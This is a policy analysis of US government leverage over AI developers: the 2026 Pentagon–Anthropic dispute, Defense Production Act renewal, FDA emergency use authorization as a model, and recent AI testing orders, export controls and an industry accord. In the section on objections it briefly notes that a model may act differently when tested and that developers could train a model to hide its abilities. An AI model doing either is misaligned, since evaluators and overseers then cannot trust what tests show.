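In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the DPA to override Anthropic's limits on the use of its Claude models. The company's terms barred using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. On February 24 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until February 27 to allow all lawful uses. If it refused, the Pentagon would either invoke the DPA or declare the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for companies whose products could endanger military systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, because the supply chain label treated Claude as a danger while invoking the DPA treated it as essential.

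It is unclear whether the DPA could have forced Anthropic to drop its usage limits, because the rules can plausibly be read either way. Title I lets the president require companies to accept and perform contracts, and Anthropic was already selling Claude to the Pentagon, so it could not claim that it did not supply the product. Anthropic could have argued that its usage limits were regular terms of sale, which a buyer has to meet under the Commerce rules. The Pentagon could have replied that terms of sale mean things like price and payment, and that the DPA would be of little use if suppliers could choose which military missions to serve.

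The government's case would have been weaker if it had wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude to do things the model refused to do, because it would have been ordering a product Anthropic did not make. The vaccine contracts offer little support for such an order, because those companies agreed to develop something new, and when Pfizer refused a priority rating, the government signed without one. The Pentagon might also have tried to use Title I's broader power to allocate materials, services and facilities. Anthropic could then have raised constitutional objections, for example that the government was dictating its model's output.

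The Pentagon never invoked the DPA, so no court had to decide the question. After Anthropic refused the demand, President Trump told federal agencies on February 27 to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the supply chain designation. Anthropic sued in March, and later that month a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's actions. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

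OpenAI's agreement to supply models for classified work gave the government less need to use compulsion. The agreement would also have made it harder to argue that Claude was a scarce good.

### Whether the DPA is still in force

Most of the DPA expires unless Congress renews it. This includes Title I, Title III and the information-gathering power that the Biden administration used to require AI safety-test reports. In 2018 Congress extended these provisions to September 30, 2025. They then lapsed for six weeks during a government shutdown, until the president signed a funding law on November 12 that extended them again (Congressional Research Service, *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026 (Division A of P.L. 119-37)*, 2025).

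As of August 2026, the DPA was set to expire on September 30. A stopgap funding law has since moved that date to December 11, according to the Congressional Record (2026). GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the president signed the law on September 2. The law also bars DOD from using its stopgap funds to start projects that had no funding the year before, which could delay a new AI program even while the DPA remains in force.

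As of November 30, Congress had not passed another stopgap. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that lawmakers expected one lasting until February or March. That stopgap would have to extend the DPA explicitly, because funding agencies does not by itself renew their expired powers.

A longer renewal now before the House, the DPA Modernization Act (H.R. 7688), would extend the law to September 30, 2031. Its sponsors introduced it on February 25, 2026, the day after Hegseth's ultimatum, though they had presumably drafted it earlier. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0 on April 15. As of August 13, it had no companion bill in the Senate.

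The bill would let the president use Title I's priority powers only to address a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. OWS would have met that test easily. A turbine order might meet it too, because President Trump declared a national energy emergency in January 2025. An order for AI chips, or a demand that a company change its terms, would need a declared emergency that it could plausibly address. If the condition also covered routine military orders, DOD would need an emergency for those too.

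The bill would loosen the rules for Title III. The DPA's fund could carry over $2 billion from year to year instead of $750 million, and purchases and subsidies above the threshold would no longer need an act of Congress. If the government wanted more compute, the bill would make it harder to move its orders ahead of other buyers' but easier to pay for new factories.

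## Getting permission to release: emergency authorization and AI safety testing

Even with a signed agreement and all the supplies it needed, a vaccine company could not sell a dose without FDA's permission. The same rule covers drugs and medical devices, as the Congressional Research Service's *Emergency Use Authorization and FDA's Related Authorities* (2018) explains, and an emergency use authorization (EUA) is an exception to it. No such rule keeps a new AI model off the US market, so an agency cannot simply copy the EUA for AI.

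### How an EUA works

Section 564 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Authorization for medical products for use in emergencies*, sets out the emergency authorization procedure. The HHS secretary must first declare that circumstances justify emergency authorizations. The declaration needs a basis, such as a public health emergency that affects national security, or a heightened risk of attack with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear agent. For Covid-19, the secretary determined on February 4, 2020 that such a public health emergency existed, and issued the declaration covering drugs and vaccines on March 27.

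FDA may then authorize a product that meets four criteria:

- The agent behind the emergency can cause a serious or life-threatening disease.
- On all the available scientific evidence, it is reasonable to believe that the product "may be effective" against the disease.
- The known and potential benefits outweigh the known and potential risks.
- There is no adequate, approved and available alternative.

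The EUA standard, "may be effective," is low. To license a vaccine, FDA must find it safe, pure and potent, and the agency normally expects large controlled trials and a full review of how the company makes it. For an EUA, the law calls for data from controlled trials only "if available." FDA can also waive its usual manufacturing rules.

In return, the company accepts conditions. Patients must be told that the product has only emergency authorization, what its risks are, and that they may refuse it. The manufacturer must keep records that the government can inspect, and FDA must arrange for reports of harmful side effects. FDA can also limit who distributes the product and who receives it.

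An EUA ends when the emergency declaration does, or earlier if FDA revokes it because the product no longer meets the criteria or to protect public health. FDA must promptly publish each authorization and revocation with its reasons. The U.S. Code leaves these decisions to "agency discretion," which makes them very hard to challenge in court.

The Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act of 2005 lets the HHS secretary protect companies and health workers from most lawsuits over products used against a declared health threat, except in cases of willful misconduct. People seriously injured by these products can apply to a federal compensation program instead.

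### Hydroxychloroquine

On March 28, 2020, the day after the declaration, FDA authorized two malaria drugs, hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine, for hospitalized Covid-19 patients who could not join a clinical trial. President Trump had promoted hydroxychloroquine publicly. The evidence was mainly laboratory results and reports on small numbers of patients. Rick Bright, who then ran BARDA, later said that political appointees had pushed to make the drugs widely available.

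In early June a large British trial called RECOVERY reported that about a quarter of hospitalized patients died within 28 days, whether or not they had received hydroxychloroquine. FDA revoked the authorization on June 15, citing that result and reports of serious heart problems.

FDA was therefore able to revoke the authorization in a little over 11 weeks, but only because British researchers were running a controlled trial. Treating patients under an EUA does not count as a clinical investigation, and it produces no comparison group. If every hospital had just given the drug to its patients, FDA would have found it much harder to tell that the drug did not work.

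### The higher bar for vaccines

FDA asked for much more from Covid-19 vaccines than section 564 required. In June 2020 it published guidance calling for at least 50% efficacy, meaning that vaccinated trial participants fell ill at no more than half the rate of those who received a placebo. To guard against a chance result, the lower end of the estimate's uncertainty range had to be above 30%. In October FDA added that trials should have followed at least half of their participants for at least two months after their last dose.

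The main reason was that vaccines go to healthy people, potentially hundreds of millions of them. A risk that a dying patient might accept is too high for someone who may never catch the disease. Serious side effects of vaccines usually appear within about six weeks of a dose, so two months of follow-up would catch most of them. That period would also show whether protection outlasted the initial immune response.

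The follow-up rule also made authorization before the November 3 presidential election practically impossible. White House officials reportedly held up the guidance for weeks. FDA published the standard on October 6, before any company had its main trial results, so neither the companies nor the White House could later argue for a standard chosen to fit the data.

### Pfizer's three weeks

Pfizer and BioNTech began their main trial on July 27, 2020. About 43,500 people received either the vaccine or a placebo, and the researchers waited for enough of them to fall ill. By the final analysis in November, 170 participants had developed Covid-19 at least a week after their second dose. Of these, 162 had received the placebo and 8 the vaccine. Since the two groups were almost equal in size, the efficacy was about 1 − 8/162, or 95%.

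Pfizer applied for an EUA on November 20, once it had the two months of safety data. FDA staff analyzed the data themselves and published their review before a public meeting of outside experts on December 10. The experts voted 17 to 4, with one abstention, that the benefits outweighed the risks for people aged 16 and over. Some who voted no thought there was too little evidence on 16- and 17-year-olds. FDA authorized the vaccine the next day, 21 days after the application.

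The evidence that the vaccine worked was as strong as FDA would normally want for a license, but the safety follow-up was still too short. When FDA licensed the vaccine in August 2021, it had at least six months of safety follow-up on about 12,000 vaccinated people. The emergency use authorization (EUA) let the public get the vaccine while that follow-up continued.

Section 564 did not require the vote by outside advisers. FDA has to consult other health officials where feasible, but it can authorize a product without asking anyone outside government, as it did with hydroxychloroquine. FDA voluntarily did much of what made the vaccine authorizations credible.

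### Which AI products an EUA can cover

Software counts as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing or treating disease, so an EUA can cover some AI. In March 2021 FDA authorized an armband from Tiger Tech Solutions that used machine learning to look for signs of Covid-19 in the wearer's blood flow. In a hospital study of 467 people without symptoms, its results matched ordinary tests for 98.6% of infected people and 94.5% of the others. FDA had also authorized CLEWICU, software that predicts which intensive care patients are about to deteriorate.

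A general AI model does not become a medical device just because people ask it about their health. A wave of AI-assisted hacking also would not justify a declaration under section 564, because the law covers emergencies involving disease or biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear agents.

No federal law requires a company to get approval before it releases a general AI model. California's 2025 law on the most advanced models requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but not to wait for permission. An EUA for AI would therefore have no approval requirement to relax. Congress would first have to ban unapproved models, and the new system would slow releases unless companies were already waiting for the government's consent.

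### Mandatory test reports, 2023 to 2025

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 took a different approach, requiring developers to report information about their most powerful models. The requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, more than any publicly known model had used at the time, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data. Developers had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, how they protected the model from theft, and how it performed in red-team tests, in which experts try to make a model do harm. They did not have to pass any test or wait for the department to respond.

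The order relied on Title VII of the DPA, which lets the president obtain information by regulation, subpoena or other means. Commerce began collecting reports in early 2024 and in September proposed a rule that would have made them quarterly. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before Commerce had finished the rule and before any court had considered whether the reporting was legal.

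The argument that it was legal starts from the text of Title VII, which covers studies of whether American industry can support national defense. The government regularly uses Title VII to survey companies. A model that can find software flaws or help design a weapon matters to defense, and officials can hardly assess it without test results.

Critics replied that Congress wrote the DPA to help the government obtain supplies, and that there was no shortage of AI models. They argued that requiring permanent reporting on a commercial product's safety is regulation, and that courts now expect Congress to explicitly authorize regulation of major economic importance. Some also raised First Amendment objections to forcing companies to describe their own products' dangers.

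The government probably had a stronger case for an occasional survey than for permanent quarterly reports. But even if it had won completely in court, that would not have given it the power to stop a release. The public would also have learned little, because Title VII lets companies ask for confidential treatment of what they submit.

### Voluntary access in 2026

The Trump administration returned to the problem after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model had exceptional hacking abilities. The administration issued Executive Order 14409 on June 2. NOTUS contrasted the order's voluntary approach with the mandatory information-sharing in Biden's order.

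The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models." Developers of these models can choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners," whom the government helps select. The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing.

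The test covers only hacking, so a model would not be covered just because it could help someone make a biological weapon. The order also does not specify what happens if the government finds a serious danger during the 30 days.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies met officials at the White House on August 4 to clear up confusion over the rules (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). The administration completed its framework for testing AI models that month but did not release it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). By September it faced a lawsuit over this secrecy (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). In October it was still unclear which models the framework covered and who could read it (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

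Some secrecy is reasonable, because developers who knew the exact test questions could train a model to hide its abilities, and a list of hacking tasks could help criminals. But that does not justify hiding the procedure. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* points out that export rules for chips already use public measures such as processor speed. Officials could keep the tests classified but publish a similar threshold, based on computing power or capability, so that developers would know whether to expect a review.

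### The export controls on Anthropic

On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026) called this a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the publicly available version of Mythos 5. Export law can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no easy way to check every user's nationality, which probably explains why Americans lost access too. The models became available again on July 1, according to Conner.

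OpenAI released GPT-5.6 two weeks after the Commerce action, at first only to a small group of partners. The company said it had planned a wider launch but limited it at the government's request. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given the company "the green light" for a broad release.

Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps together amount to licensing without explicit authority from Congress. The center is a liberal think tank and a frequent critic of the administration, but the sequence of events supports the argument. A company that has just watched the government force a competitor's product off the market will not treat the next request as optional. Conner accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may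 have been legitimate. His complaint is that nobody outside the government can tell whether it was, particularly since the Pentagon was already in a legal fight with Anthropic.

Export controls are poorly suited to this job. They give the Commerce Department wide discretion, and Congress has exempted most decisions under them from the usual requirements for public comment and judicial review. They also regulate who may receive a technology, so they do not fit a model that is as dangerous in American hands as in foreign ones. Heath's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) similarly criticizes the June order as an attempt to avoid ordinary rulemaking and accountability in court.

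### The September accord

On September 29, President Trump signed another executive order on AI. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), its purpose was to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in government use. The accord he signed the same day with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia had more substance. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers of protection. Companies are to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and unauthorized hacking, have an internal team check those controls, hire an independent auditor, and put an independent committee of the board in charge of the results.

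The accord covers more kinds of risk than the June order, including biological and chemical threats. But it sets no level of danger at which a company must withhold a model and creates no new legal requirements. Trump called the accord "morally binding." Anthropic's Dario Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

The table compares these arrangements with an EUA.

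| Arrangement | Published criteria | Outside advice | Published reasons | Power to stop or withdraw a product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUA | Yes, in the statute | Optional, but FDA used a public panel for vaccines | Required | Yes |
| Test reports under the 2023 order | Threshold for reporting, but no pass mark | None required | No decision to explain | No |
| Framework under the June 2026 order | No, and the test is classified | Government agencies only | None required | None in the order |
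| Export controls on Anthropic | No public standard for models | None required | None required | Yes |
| September 2026 accord | General commitments, but no pass mark | Independent auditor | None required | None for the government |

Of the four AI arrangements, only the export controls could take a model off the market, and they had almost none of the safeguards of an emergency use authorization (EUA).

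### The case for an EUA-like process

If the government is already deciding when companies may release models, it should do so under published rules. A process like emergency use authorization would set the criteria in advance and require officials to explain each decision publicly. That would protect companies from favoritism and the public from bad models.

A similar authorization for AI models would also allow a limited release. FDA can restrict an authorized product to certain users, require reports of harm and change the terms as evidence comes in. Similarly, a developer could first offer a model with strong hacking abilities to hospitals and banks, so that they could fix their software, and report any misuse before releasing the model to everyone. The June order's trusted partners serve much the same purpose, but the public cannot see how the government chooses them.

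FDA's argument for a higher vaccine standard also applies to AI models. A widely used model can harm people who never chose to use it, such as someone whose computer is hacked with its help. That is a reason to ask for strong evidence before a general release, even if a lower standard would do for a small group of expert users.

### The case against

Researchers could count the outcome in Pfizer's trial, but they have no equally good measure of AI safety. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a proposed federal framework, objects that there are no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control, or even hacking and weapons-related abilities. The proposal would leave a Commerce Department center to develop these methods later with the companies whose models it would test. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing Trump’s Executive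 Order on AI Oversight* likewise says that the hardest part of carrying out the June order is deciding what counts as a covered model.

This is the most serious objection, though it is stronger against some tests than others. Evaluators can check whether a model breaks into a particular system. It is much harder to show that the model will behave well over months of independent work, since it may act differently when tested. An official who had to certify general safety would be guessing. A process limited to a few measurable abilities could start sooner, but passing it would not mean that a model was safe.

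Time is another difficulty. The FDA reviewed Pfizer's application in only three weeks because the company had already spent four months on a trial designed to meet a published standard. The June order gives the government up to 30 days with a model, but the government has no comparable evidence to start from. A two-month follow-up would help, but developers replace their models every few months, and each new version might need another review.

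Some of the EUA's criteria also fit AI poorly. FDA must find that no adequate approved alternative exists, but for most tasks last year's AI model is an adequate alternative. An EUA lasts only as long as the emergency, and nobody expects powerful AI to go away. The law on EUAs also gives companies little basis for challenging a denial in court. A vaccine maker that is denied an EUA can still seek a license through the ordinary process, which courts can review. An AI developer would have no ordinary process to turn to, so it would need a right of appeal within the emergency process.

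Revocation works only if the developer still controls the model. Anthropic could shut off Fable because users reached it through the company's computers. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, anyone who has copied them can keep running it. For these open-weight models, only a decision made before release can be effective. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government a narrow path to regulating them. It is unclear whether weights are speech, but *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections either way. In practice, that would mean clear standards, quick decisions and access to a judge.

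A mandatory system with those protections needs an act of Congress, and pending bills cover parts of it. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require independent audits and security testing, according to Tech Policy Press, and Conner describes the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to address some of the same problems. The administration could publish its framework, put its methods before a panel of outside experts and explain its decisions without a new law. FDA did all three for vaccines in the last three months of 2020, under much greater time pressure.
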